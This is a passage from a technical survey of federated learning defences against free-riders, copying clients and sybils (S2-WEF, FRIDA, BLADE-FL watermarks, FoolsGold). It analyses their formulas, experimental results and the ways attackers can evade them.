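Here $w_T$ and $w_{T-1}$ are the last two global models, $e$ is the number of local steps, and $\sigma$ is 0.00001 for images and 0.000001 for the ADULT data. After each step the free-rider updates its counts as an honest client would. The noise pushes weights near the average above it in some steps and below it in others, so the counts are no longer all 0 or $e$, and free-riders no longer submit identical matrices.

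His own test, S2-WEF, uses the fact that the server also knows $w_T$ and $w_{T-1}$. In each round, it works as follows:

1. The server marks the weights that moved more than average between the last two global models and gives each a count of $e$. The result is the matrix that a client resending the global step would submit.
2. It scores each client's similarity to this simulated matrix by dividing their cosine by their Euclidean distance, with a small constant added to avoid division by zero.
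3. It computes the deviation score from the current matrices alone, without adding up past rounds.
4. It places each client on a plane according to the two scores, after subtracting the median of each and dividing by the typical distance from the median. A clustering algorithm then splits the clients into two groups. If the groups are not clearly separate, the server flags nobody.
5. Otherwise, it takes the group further from the median and removes all its members from the round, provided that at least half of them exceed the cut-off for one of the scores.

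Nakamura tested S2-WEF on MNIST, ADULT, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using IID and non-IID data and five attacks. One of ten clients began free-riding in the third round. S2-WEF scored at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations and 0.86 in the other. The table compares it with the 2022 test, using only the current round's matrix, on the camouflage attack.

| Dataset | 2022 test, IID | 2022 test, non-IID | S2-WEF, IID | S2-WEF, non-IID |
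|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ADULT | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Neither score was enough by itself. On ADULT, the deviation score alone found none of the camouflaged free-riders, while the similarity score found 99.6% of them. The deviation score found all the free-riders who added noise directly to the global model, but the similarity score found none of them. The test still worked when up to 40% of clients were free-riders, but because it uses medians, it requires most clients to be honest.

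False alarms are a greater problem when there are no free-riders. In that case, S2-WEF flagged 8.8% of clients on ADULT and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, which with ten clients means excluding nearly one honest client per round on average. The vote in step 5 cannot prevent this when the client with the highest deviation forms a group of its own, because that client always exceeds the cut-off. The exclusions had little effect on the model, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.3% to 90.1%, but they would matter more if the operator also withheld payment. The lowest score, 0.86, came from one of five runs on non-IID data, in which an honest client's matrix happened to look like the simulated one.

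Both frequency tests rely on a record that the client writes itself. Nakamura points out that a client who once trained honestly could learn what genuine matrices look like and invent new ones, though he did not test this. Resending an old matrix might even be enough. He suggests switching at random between layers. If the server announces the layer in advance, the client needs to fake only that one, so the server should ask afterwards. Honest clients must then keep counts for every layer the server might choose.

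### Checking for traces of training data

FRIDA, the detector that Recasens and colleagues built, uses privacy attacks to test whether a client's update came from real training. *Membership inference* determines whether a model was trained on a particular example. *Property inference* reveals facts about a whole dataset, such as how many examples belong to each class. If updates from real training leak such information and fake updates do not, the leak can serve as evidence of training.

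For the membership tests, the server sends all clients the same new set of 100 labelled examples, called *canaries*, in each round. Clients train on their own data and then make three passes over the canaries. The server can check for the canaries' influence in two ways.

The server measures each uploaded model's prediction error, or loss, on the canaries. A client that skipped training should have a higher loss, and the server flags any client whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average.

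**Cosine.** The server computes the gradient of each canary and of 100 private examples, then takes the cosine between each gradient and the client's update. In large networks, the gradients of different examples are almost perpendicular. If an update is the sum of $m$ perpendicular gradients of equal length, its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{m}$, and its cosine with any other gradient is about 0. A client with 4,000 examples and 100 canaries, each counted once, would have a cosine of about 0.016 with each canary, whereas random vectors with 500,000 entries typically have cosines of about 0.0014. The server compares the cosines for the canaries with those for the private examples using a *t*-test, and flags the client if it finds no significant difference.

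The 5% significance level here sets the chance that a free-rider passes in a given round, rather than the false-alarm rate, as it usually would. The false-alarm rate depends on how strongly honest training on the canaries shows up in the update.

The property tests need no canaries and no extra work from clients. The server estimates each client's mixture of classes from the last layer of its update, using artificial examples made of noise for comparison. It can then apply either of two tests:

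- The **consistency test** measures how much a client's estimated mixture changes from one round to the next. Honest clients keep the same data, so their changes should be similar in size, while a free-rider's may be smaller or larger.
- The **diversity test** tries to reproduce the estimated mixture by combining an even mixture, which pure noise would suggest, with the average of all clients' mixtures, which a resent global step would suggest. A close fit points to a free-rider.

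The table shows average F1 scores for eight clients, one of them a free-rider that resends the global step with noise of calculated length.

| Test | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, strongly non-IID | CIFAR-100, IID | CIFAR-100, strongly non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary loss | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Canary cosine | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Diversity | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
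| Norm check | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The consistency test was useless on strongly non-IID data from CIFAR-10, since a server that flagged all eight clients would score 0.22. The cosine test's 0.11 is probably a misprint, or at least unreliable. Its published standard deviation of 0.67 is impossible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, and the same test scored 0.73 with two free-riders. The clearest gains over the norm check are on IID data from CIFAR-100, where a free-rider can match the norm of honest updates but its updates still show no sign of training.

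More passes over the canaries make the loss test more accurate. Against a resent step with ordinary noise, the test scored 0.80 on IID data with one pass, 0.95 with three and 0.98 with five. On strongly non-IID data, five passes raised the score only to 0.66.

Recasens and colleagues also ran the tests with 100 clients, a small network and IID data from CIFAR-10. The free-riders sent back the global step with ordinary noise added.

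| Test | 10 free-riders | 20 free-riders | 40 free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary cosine | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Canary loss | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Diversity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Norm check | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Flagging everyone | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

With 40 free-riders, the loss test and the norm check did worse than flagging every client, and the two property tests did hardly any better. All four use a relative cut-off, which shifts as the number of free-riders grows, whereas the cosine test examines each client separately.

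A free-rider can defeat the cosine test by training only on the canaries. An honest client with 4,000 examples trains once on each of them and three times on each of 100 canaries, so the free-rider does about 7% of the normal work. Recasens and colleagues found that the free-rider's cosines looked the same as an honest client's, but its loss on the canaries still stood out. They expect the property tests to catch it too, but they report measurements only for the two membership tests.

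### The privacy cost of checking for training

The information that proves a client trained also reveals something about its data. A server's estimate of a hospital's mixture of classes may reveal how common each diagnosis is there. The membership tests use examples that the server supplied, but the server could run the same calculation on a patient's record to find out whether a hospital had trained on it. FRIDA also needs access to individual updates, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation. Recasens and colleagues suggest splitting the job between two servers, one that holds the clients' identities and one that receives their updates. This protects clients only as long as the servers do not share this information with each other.

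Clients can also protect themselves with *local differential privacy*, limiting the size of their updates and adding noise so that no single example has much influence. Recasens and colleagues tested three levels of this protection with one free-rider among eight clients. The loss test's score fell to between 0.04 and 0.23, and the cosine test's fell to between 0.20 and 0.25, about what flagging every client would score. These results would be expected if the noise also hid the canaries in honest updates.

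The property tests were more robust because they depend on whole datasets. The diversity test scored at least 0.88 against two of the disguises but only 0.16 to 0.39 against a re-sent step with ordinary noise. The consistency test scored about 0.6 against that disguise. An operator who allows strong privacy noise therefore cannot use the membership tests at all and cannot rely on the property tests to catch every free-rider.

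### Lazy clients on a public ledger

Copying another client's upload is easiest when uploads are public. *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with no server, where every client broadcasts its trained model to all the others and averages the models itself. The clients then compete to solve a computational puzzle (*mining*), and the winner adds the round's models to a *blockchain*, a shared record that everyone keeps a copy of. If training takes $\tau$ steps of length $\alpha$ and mining takes time $\beta$, a round lasts $\tau\alpha + \beta$.

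A lazy client can wait for another client's model, add noise to it and broadcast the result as its own. This saves the client the training time $\tau\alpha$, which it can spend on mining. Clients in this system sign their models digitally, but a signature only proves who sent a model, and the lazy client signs the copy with its own name.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2020), in *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain*, propose a hidden mark that survives added noise. Each client generates a *pseudo-noise sequence*, a long series of numbers that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how the client produced it. The client adds this secret sequence to its parameters before broadcasting them, then checks every other client's upload for it. If it finds a match, it publishes the sequence so that the other clients can repeat the check, and they may then ignore the copier's future uploads.

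The check uses *cross-correlation*. Suppose client $i$ uploads $u_i = w_i + a s_i$, where $w_i$ holds its $d$ parameters, every entry of $s_i$ is +1 or −1, and $a$ sets the strength of the mark. For another client's upload $u_j$, it computes

$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{m=1}^{d} s_{i,m}\, u_{j,m}$$

If $u_j$ is unrelated to the sequence, positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the result is close to 0. If client $j$ copied $u_i$, every entry of $u_j$ contains $a s_{i,m}$. Multiplying by $s_{i,m}$ turns that part into $a$, so the result is close to $a$. Any noise the copier added mostly cancels too.

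Ma and colleagues tested this with sequences of 25,400 values. They express the strength of the mark as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power (average squared value) of the parameters divided by the power of the sequence. The parameters have twice the power of the sequence at 3 decibels (dB), four times at 6 dB and eight times at 9 dB.

| Lazy clients detected | 9 dB | 6 dB | 3 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
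| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 93.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 97.5% | 99.6% |

In a test with 20 clients holding non-IID data, of which six (30%) were lazy, accuracy fell by 22.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 19.6% on CIFAR-10. Detection with marks at 6 dB recovered 18% and 13.8% respectively. If all these figures are percentage points, a gap of about four to six points remained. The paper does not report how often the check accused honest clients.

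The detection rates are lower than the formula suggests. At 9 dB, the correlation with an unrelated upload should have a standard deviation of about 0.019$a$, so the correlation with a copy should be more than 50 standard deviations higher. By this calculation, a copier would need to add enough noise to swamp the model to avoid detection, so the misses of about 7% must have a cause that the formula leaves out.

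### Removing the mark

A mark that strong is easy to find. In the earlier example, the global model has norm 100 and the update has norm 1, so a typical entry of the update is 1% as large as a typical parameter. At 3 dB, each entry of the sequence is 71% as large as a typical parameter. Every client knows the global model, so a copier can subtract it from the upload it wants to copy. This leaves the sequence plus an update too small to change most of the sequence's signs. If the sequence has only two values, as in the formula, the copier can read it off, subtract it and keep the update. The mark also disturbs the model, because honest clients' uploads still contain their sequences when everyone averages them.

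A weaker mark would avoid both problems if clients subtracted the global model before computing the correlation. If each entry of the sequence is a tenth as large as a typical entry of the update, the copier can no longer read the signs, but with 25,400 parameters a copy still stands out by about 16 standard deviations. If the copier adds noise as large as the update itself, the figure falls to 11. If it instead averages 19 honest uploads, the figure falls to 3.7 (assuming that the updates are perpendicular), which leaves little margin. The figure grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so copies would stand out more in larger models.

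A dishonest client could falsely accuse any other client of copying by claiming that the signs of the global model's parameters were its secret sequence. Those signs correlate with every upload, including its own. To prevent this, clients could generate their sequences from short random seeds by an agreed method and publish the seed as evidence. Nobody could realistically find a seed that reproduces the signs of a given model.

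Clients can also make copying harder by exchanging hashes before uploads. Each client publishes the hash of its upload and broadcasts the upload itself only after all the hashes are in. A copier has to commit to its upload before it has seen anyone else's. This does not stop two clients that cooperate, and it delays every round until the slowest client has finished training.

### Copies of real work

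Tests for free-riding are not enough to catch the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, in which every adversary copies the same honest client. With five copiers among 25 clients, the copied client's data make up 24% of the average. Because the copied upload comes from real training, it has an ordinary norm and carries traces of the canaries, and its mixture of classes stays the same from round to round because the original client's data do. FRIDA would accept it, and so would the frequency tests if the adversary also obtained the original client's matrix.

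A hidden sequence could expose a mimic if the copied client, or a server that knows that client's sequence, can examine the other uploads. Gauntlet's test, described in the section on thresholds, can also expose a mimic because each participant trains on different data.

A federated learning server could get a similar effect by giving each client different canaries. If A copied D's upload, the cosine test would find no trace of A's canaries and a clear trace of D's, so the server could also tell which of them did the training. A could train on its own canaries after copying, but D's canaries would probably still be detectable, so the server would have to test each upload for every client's canaries. Recasens and colleagues tested only canaries that all clients share.

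## Reducing the weight of clients that resemble each other

Sybils that actually train can pass tests for free-riding, even if they all train on the same mislabelled images. FoolsGold, a defence Fung and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for such sybils by comparing clients with each other. In each round it gives every client a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as the client's updates become more similar to another client's. The server needs no estimate of the number of sybils, no data of its own and no change to the clients' software.

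### From similarities to weights

The server first adds up everything that each client has sent so far. With $\Delta_{i,t}$ for the update of client $i$ in round $t$, the client's *update history* after $T$ rounds is

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

Over many rounds, the differences that random batches cause between sybils average out.

The server then computes a cosine for every pair of histories, giving each parameter $m$ a weight $S_m$ for its importance:

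$$c_{ij} = \frac{\sum_m S_m H_{i,m} H_{j,m}}{\sqrt{\sum_m S_m H_{i,m}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m S_m H_{j,m}^2}}$$

If every $S_m$ is 1, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. Otherwise, the server measures the importance of each parameter in the global model's output layer by its size. It can use those sizes as weights, or keep the largest parameters and ignore the rest. Either way, sybils gain less by filling irrelevant parameters with random numbers.

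For each client the server notes the closest match:

$$v_i = \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$$

It takes the maximum because one close match is enough to suggest a sybil. An average over all clients could miss two sybils among many dissimilar honest clients.

An honest client may also resemble the sybils somewhat, especially if it holds data on the class they are targeting. The next step, *pardoning*, reduces the similarity that counts against such a client. For every pair in which $v_j > v_i$, the server replaces

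$$c_{ij} \leftarrow c_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

The reduction applies only to client $i$, the one of the two with the lower maximum similarity to any other client. Client $j$ keeps the original value, so $c_{ij}$ and $c_{ji}$ may now differ.

The server turns the similarities into provisional weights and rescales them so that the largest is 1:

$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i}{\max_k \alpha_k}$$

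Rescaling relies on at least one client being honest. It also protects honest clients who all resemble each other equally. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, every provisional weight is 0.1, and rescaling restores them all to 1, whether the clients are all honest or all sybils.

The last adjustment pushes the weights towards the two ends of the scale:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

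The logarithm is the *logit* function, which is very negative near 0 and very large near 1. The server clips results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The constant $\kappa$ sets how steep the transition is. With $\kappa = 1$, as in the experiments, a rescaled weight below 0.38 becomes 0, and one above 0.62 becomes 1.

Without the logit step, a large enough group of sybils could still outweigh the honest clients. If 990 sybils each kept a weight of 0.02, their total weight would be 19.8, almost twice that of ten honest clients. The logit step reduces each sybil's weight to exactly 0, so adding more accounts does not help the attacker.

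Finally, the server applies the weighted updates:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Delta_{i,t}$$

The weights no longer depend on how many examples each client declares, so a client gains nothing by inflating its number. They also no longer add up to 1, so ten honest clients with full weight would move the model ten times as far as their average update unless the learning rate is lowered to compensate. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe a version that divides the weights by their total, which gives an ordinary weighted average.

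### Two sybils and one honest client

Suppose two sybils have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each other, and an honest client has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with both. The honest client's highest similarity is lower than the sybils', so pardoning multiplies its similarity to each sybil by 0.10/0.98.

| Step | Each sybil | Honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| After pardoning | 0.98 | 0.01 |
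| Provisional weight | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| After rescaling | 0.02 | 1 |
| After the logit step, before clipping | −3.4 | infinite |
| Final weight | 0 | 1 |

The model therefore moves along the honest client's update alone. (The logit of 1 involves a division by zero, so software has to handle that case separately.)

In this example the honest client would have kept its full weight even without pardoning. Pardoning makes a difference if that client's cosine with the sybils is 0.60 and there is a fourth client that resembles nobody. Without pardoning, the first honest client would then end up with a weight of 0.09. Pardoning lowers its similarity to 0.60 × 0.60/0.98 = 0.37, so it keeps a weight of 1. At a cosine of 0.80, pardoning lowers the similarity only to 0.65, and the client loses all its weight.

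Pardoning also does not help two clients that are each other's closest match, because then $v_i = v_j$. If two hospitals with similar patients have a cosine of 0.7 and a third client resembles neither, both hospitals get weight 0. So do a lazy client and the client it copies in every round. FoolsGold thus discards every member of a matched group, which makes it vulnerable to the copying trick described in the section on thresholds.

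Rescaling can magnify small differences between honest clients. For example, among four honest clients, A and B might have a cosine similarity of 0.97, while every other pair has 0.90. The provisional weights are then 0.03 for A and B and 0.10 for C and D. Rescaling turns these into 0.3 and 1, and the logit step turns those into 0 and 1. A and B lose all their influence because their closest match is at 0.97 instead of 0.90.

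### What adding up the rounds does

A simple model shows how histories expose sybils. Let every sybil's update be the same signal of length 1 plus fresh noise of length $r$, which comes from the random choice of examples. If the noise is perpendicular to the signal and to all other noise, two sybils' updates have a cosine of $1/(1+r^2)$ in any one round. After $T$ rounds, the signal in each history has length $T$, but the noise has grown only to $r\sqrt{T}$, because independent noise partly cancels. The cosine between the histories is therefore

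$$\frac{T^2}{T^2 + r^2 T} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2/T}$$

Honest clients also share a signal, since they are working on the same task. But each client's own data add a part that stays the same from round to round, and summing does not remove it. If that part has length $p$, and the parts of different clients are perpendicular, the cosine between two honest histories is

$$\frac{1}{1 + p^2 + r^2/T}$$

The table uses $r = 3$ for all clients and $p = 1$ for honest ones. The sybils' weight is calculated assuming that at least one other client resembles no others, so rescaling leaves the weights unchanged.

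| Rounds | Cosine between sybils | Weight of each sybil | Cosine between honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.46 |

In one round the sybils look almost the same as honest clients, but after 50 rounds they are easy to tell apart. The cosine similarity between honest clients' histories also rises, towards $1/(1+p^2)$, or 0.5 here. With $p = 0.5$ it would rise towards 0.8, well into the range where FoolsGold excludes clients if no others resemble each other more closely. If all clients' data come from one distribution, $p$ is close to 0, and honest clients' histories become as similar as the sybils'. Comparing histories therefore helps only if honest clients' data differ more than the sybils' data do.

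A running total also keeps the updates from the first rounds, which are long and point in similar directions. Suppose honest updates have a shared part of length 3 and fresh noise of length 1 for ten rounds, and the shared part then drops to 0.1 for the next 100 rounds while the noise stays the same. Two honest clients' updates in a single late round have a cosine of about 0.01. Their totals over all 110 rounds have a cosine of 0.94, although totals over only the last 100 would have a cosine of 0.50. Wan and colleagues found that honest cosines fall towards zero during training, but a check based on full histories may not benefit from this. A server could limit the problem by dropping old rounds from the total.

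A client's history is useful only if the client keeps participating. In the example above, a sybil keeps its full weight for the first five rounds, so an adversary who replaces all its accounts every five rounds would never lose any weight. Fung and colleagues call accounts that leave and rejoin like this "churners" and present FoolsGold as a defence against sybils that stay. Honest clients may also appear too rarely for a history to form, as they would in the Stack Overflow data in the section on thresholds.

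### Tests on four datasets

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four classification tasks. Each task had one honest client per class, and that client held all the training data for the class.

| Dataset | Honest clients | Input features | Rounds | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 784 | 3,000 | 50 |
| VGGFace2 (photographs of ten people) | 10 | 150,528 | 500 | 8 |
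| KDDCup (network traffic) | 23 | 41 | 3,000 | 50 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 50 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

The photograph experiments used SqueezeNet and VGGNet11, two deep networks pretrained to classify other images. The remaining tasks used a single-layer model. In the standard attack, five sybils trained on examples of one class labelled as another. Other attacks used one malicious client, five groups of five sybils with different targets, or 990 sybils against ten honest clients. On KDDCup, five sybils each relabelled a different kind of hostile traffic as normal.

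The papers show most of these results as bar charts, but Fung and colleagues' slides from the 2020 conference give some of the numbers for FoolsGold, which are listed below.

| Attack | Accuracy, MNIST | Attack success, MNIST | Accuracy, VGGFace2 | Attack success, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – | 78% | – |
| 1 malicious client | 74% | 23% | 62% | 44% |
| 5 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | 78% | 0.1% |
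| 990 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | not given | not given |

Plain federated averaging without an attack reached 91% on MNIST and 75% on VGGFace2, so FoolsGold did not lower accuracy in these settings. The task was easy, however, because each honest client held only one class, while all five sybils used the same mislabelled class.

Fung and colleagues state that these runs also used neither histories nor importance weights, which they tested separately. FoolsGold compared only the current round's updates and gave all the compared parameters equal weight. The headline results are therefore evidence for single-round cosines combined with pardoning, rescaling and the logit step. The model above suggests that history was unnecessary because averaging a batch of $b$ examples shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{b}$. In that model, one round with a batch of 50 gives the same cosine as 50 rounds with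 single examples.

Small batches, which make sybils' updates less alike, seldom helped the adversary. Fung and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 100 examples, with honest clients and sybils using the same batch size. Attack success rates were below 0.4% on MNIST and 0% on KDDCup. The defense clearly failed only on Amazon reviews with batches of one example, where the rate reached 4.76%, which they attribute to the dataset's large number of features. Two reviews share few words, so updates from single reviews may have little in common even if both carry the same false label.

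Sybils can also mix mislabelled data with correct data. On MNIST, Fung and colleagues varied the mislabelled share from 20% to 80%, and the attack success rate never exceeded 0.3%. They attribute this to the defence's use of histories, but the general settings they describe leave histories out, so it is unclear which version of the defence produced the result. They also ran the five-sybil attack for all 90 ways of mistaking one digit for another, and the highest success rate was 2%.

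Werthenbach and Pouwelse later repeated a comparison of FoolsGold with federated averaging on CIFAR-10, using LeNet-5, and FoolsGold again resisted sybils much better. In decentralised learning, its performance depended heavily on which nodes were connected to each other.

Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold's running time (under 1.5 seconds for 50 clients) was negligible when clients trained a deep network on a graphics processor.

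### Removing one part at a time

Fung and colleagues tested whether each part of FoolsGold was necessary by comparing the full method with versions that each lacked one part. They chose a different attack for each comparison. In the table, the target class is the class the adversary wants the model to predict.

| Attack and version | Overall error | Attack success | Error on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
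| 5 sybils, MNIST, complete | 13.6% | 0.26% | 13.2% |
| Without history | 17.8% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| 5 attacks on one class, KDDCup, complete | 4.10% | 0.57% | 19.7% |
| Without pardoning | 19.8% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 990 sybils, MNIST, complete | 15.6% | 0.18% | 17.1% |
| Without the logit step | 47.3% | 92.9% | 19.1% |

In the history test, the sybils trained on single examples, and 80% of their data was mislabelled. Two sybils would often draw examples with different labels in the same round, making their updates look unrelated. Over many rounds, both send mostly poisoned updates, so their histories become similar. Comparing histories should help most in this condition, and it cut the attack success rate from 35.3% to 0.26%.

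Without pardoning, FoolsGold stopped the KDDCup attack completely but also stopped the model from recognising normal traffic, probably because the honest client with the normal traffic pushes the model towards the same label as the sybils. Normal traffic makes up about a fifth of the data, so losing that class accounts for nearly all of the 19.8% overall error. Pardoning restored most of the honest client's contribution, though the model still misclassified 19.7% of normal traffic.

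Without the logit step, 990 sybils succeeded almost completely, which confirms that small remaining weights are dangerous. The complete version had an overall error of 15.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the 91% accuracy in the slides for what appears to be the same attack. The settings may have differed, but neither the papers nor the slides explain the gap.

### A single attacker

FoolsGold does worst against a single malicious client, because that client has no partner to resemble. On MNIST, FoolsGold reduced the attack success rate to 23%, from 35.9% with plain averaging in the opening section's experiment. But it also reduced the model's overall accuracy to 74%, from about 86% with plain averaging. The 86% is an estimate that combines the published accuracies for the digit 1 and the other digits.

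The extra errors probably come from reducing the weight of an honest client. A client that labels 1s as 7s raises the model's output for 7, and so does the honest client that holds the real 7s. If these two are each other's closest match, pardoning cannot help the honest one.

A second test gave a similar result. In a *backdoor attack*, the adversary puts a small mark on its training images and gives them all the same label, so that the model learns to assign that label to any marked image. Fung and colleagues used a white pixel in the corner and the label 7. When one client attacked this way, the attack success rate was 0, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model had become poor at recognising 7s. They recommend combining FoolsGold with a filter that can remove a small, fixed number of attackers.

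### Honest clients with similar data

Fung and colleagues ran a test that appears only in the first version of the paper, from August 2018. They gave each honest client its own class and the classes of the next few clients, increasing the overlap in steps until every client held every class. Five sybils attacked at each step.

As the overlap grew, accuracy fell on MNIST, Amazon and especially KDDCup, because FoolsGold penalised honest clients that shared classes. On KDDCup the attack also succeeded at overlaps of 60% and 80%. When every client held every class, accuracy was good again on MNIST and Amazon but remained very poor on KDDCup. Rescaling may explain the recovery, because at full overlap honest clients are about equally similar and rescaling can restore all of them. At partial overlap, however, some honest clients resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

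Fung and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the number of features. KDDCup has only 41, so two clients with data from the same class are more likely to send similar updates. The 2018 version of the paper therefore lists similar data among honest clients as a limitation and says that the effect depends strongly on the task.

The 2020 conference version replaces this test with a grid. Part of each client's data is drawn evenly from all classes, and the rest comes from one class. Fung and colleagues set the even part to five values from 0% to 100%, separately for the ten honest clients and the five sybils, which gives 25 combinations per dataset. On MNIST, the attack success rate was 0.2% or 0.3% in every combination. They report a maximum below 1% for both datasets, although one combination on VGGFace2 shows 1.2%, which is two or three of the roughly 220 test photographs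 per person.

The grid shows that sybils cannot easily evade FoolsGold by making their data more varied. But it does not measure false alarms and omits KDDCup, the dataset where they were most severe in 2018. The conference version still says that FoolsGold relies on sufficiently dissimilar data but no longer lists this as a separate limitation.

### Other changes between the versions

The revised papers add VGGFace2 with its two deep networks, and tests against backdoor attacks, which the first version had excluded. They also make the comparison with Multi-Krum fairer. In 2018, Fung and colleagues configured Multi-Krum for two attackers regardless of how many there were, but in the revised papers they used the true number.

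The logit formula changed too. The 2018 version has no $\kappa$ and places the 0.5 inside the logarithm:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \ln\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

After pardoning and rescaling, this sets a client's weight to 0 above a similarity of 0.67 instead of 0.62, and leaves it at 1 below 0.31 instead of 0.38. But the results of removing each part are identical to the last digit in 2018 and 2020, so the code probably stayed the same and the first formula was a misprint.

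A convergence proof added in the revised versions has a similar problem. Its cut-offs fit the formula $\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$, which agrees with the published algorithm only at $\kappa = 1$. At $\kappa = 2$, the algorithm moves from full weight to none between similarities of 0.50 and 0.62, while the range in the proof is 0.27 to 0.73. An operator who wants a sharper or softer transition should therefore calculate the cut-offs from the formula in the code.

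The proof also assumes two conditions that an operator would want to check: sybils' histories converge on one direction, and the best updates for any two honest clients have a cosine similarity below the lower cut-off, which is 0.38 at $\kappa = 1$. Under these conditions, FoolsGold removes the sybils and leaves the honest clients alone, so training proceeds as if the sybils were absent. Honest clients with overlapping data may not meet the second condition.

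The conference version is also more explicit about which sybils FoolsGold can stop. Fung and colleagues classify attacks by the adversary's goal, the sybils' data, how closely the sybils coordinate and whether they stay in training. FoolsGold covers sybils that share a dataset, remain in training and try to teach the model one particular mistake. It does not cover *training inflation*, in which sybils interfere with the signals the server uses to decide when to stop training. In a run on MNIST with ten honest clients, five sybils could prolong training for as long as the adversary liked. Fung and colleagues tested this attack against plain averaging and Multi-Krum, but not against FoolsGold. They found two ways for coordinated sybils to get past FoolsGold. The sybils can add noise that cancels in the average, or send poisoned updates only while their histories look different enough.

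## How small perturbations get past a similarity threshold

Sybils trying to push the model in one direction can each add their own perturbation to a shared update. If the perturbations are large enough, no pair of uploads crosses the server's similarity threshold. However, the perturbations also lengthen the uploads and may weaken the attack. The size of these effects depends on what the server measures and how well the sybils coordinate.

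### Independent noise

Let the shared update $a$ have norm $A$, and let sybil $i$ send $a + \zeta_i$, where $\zeta_i$ is random noise of norm $Z$. In a model with many parameters, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to $a$ and to each other. When the server subtracts one sybil's upload from another's, $a$ cancels and only noise remains, so

$$\text{distance} \approx Z\sqrt{2}, \qquad \text{cosine} \approx \frac{A^2}{A^2 + Z^2}$$

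To get past a Euclidean cut-off $t$, the sybils need noise of norm $t/\sqrt{2}$, regardless of the attack's strength or the number of parameters in the model. Extra parameters only reduce the noise per parameter, as they do for a free-rider who has to pass a norm check.

The server cannot keep raising $t$ indefinitely. Honest updates whose individual parts have length $e$ lie $e\sqrt{2}$ apart, and sybils that add noise of norm $Z = e$ are just as far from each other. No distance threshold can then separate the two groups. If the server sets $t$ at 60% of the median honest distance, as in the section on thresholds, noise of norm $0.6e$ is enough to get past the check.

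Against a cosine cut-off $c$, the noise has to grow with the attack:

$$Z = A\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}}$$

Noise a third as long as the attack $A$ is enough to get past a cut-off of 0.9. Lowering the cosine between two uploads to 0.5 takes noise as long as $A$, and lowering it to 0.1 takes noise three times as long as $A$.

Averaging $m$ sybil uploads then reduces the norm of the noise from $Z$ to $Z/\sqrt{m}$ and leaves $a$ unchanged. With 25 sybils and $Z = A$, the remaining noise is a fifth as long as $a$. It also points in a random direction, so hardly any of it counteracts the attack.

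### Noise that cancels

Two sybils that coordinate can remove the noise from the average altogether. Fung and colleagues describe a pair that draws one noise vector $\zeta$ and sends

$$a + \zeta \quad \text{and} \quad a - \zeta$$

The mean of the two uploads is exactly $a$. They lie $2Z$ apart, and if $\zeta$ is perpendicular to $a$, their cosine is

$$\frac{A^2 - Z^2}{A^2 + Z^2}$$

For example, suppose two sybils start from the same update $a = (1, 0)$ and use the perturbation $\zeta = (0, 0.5)$. One sends $a + \zeta = (1, 0.5)$ and the other sends $a - \zeta = (1, -0.5)$. These uploads have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and still average to $(1, 0)$.

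Opposite noise lowers the cosine faster than independent noise of the same length, because the inner product of the two noise vectors is negative rather than zero. The table gives the length of noise a pair needs to get past each cut-off and the norm of each resulting upload, both as multiples of $A$.

| Cosine cut-off | Independent noise | Norm of upload | Zero-sum noise | Norm of upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
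| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 1.53 | 1.83 | 0.73 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 0.90 | 1.35 |

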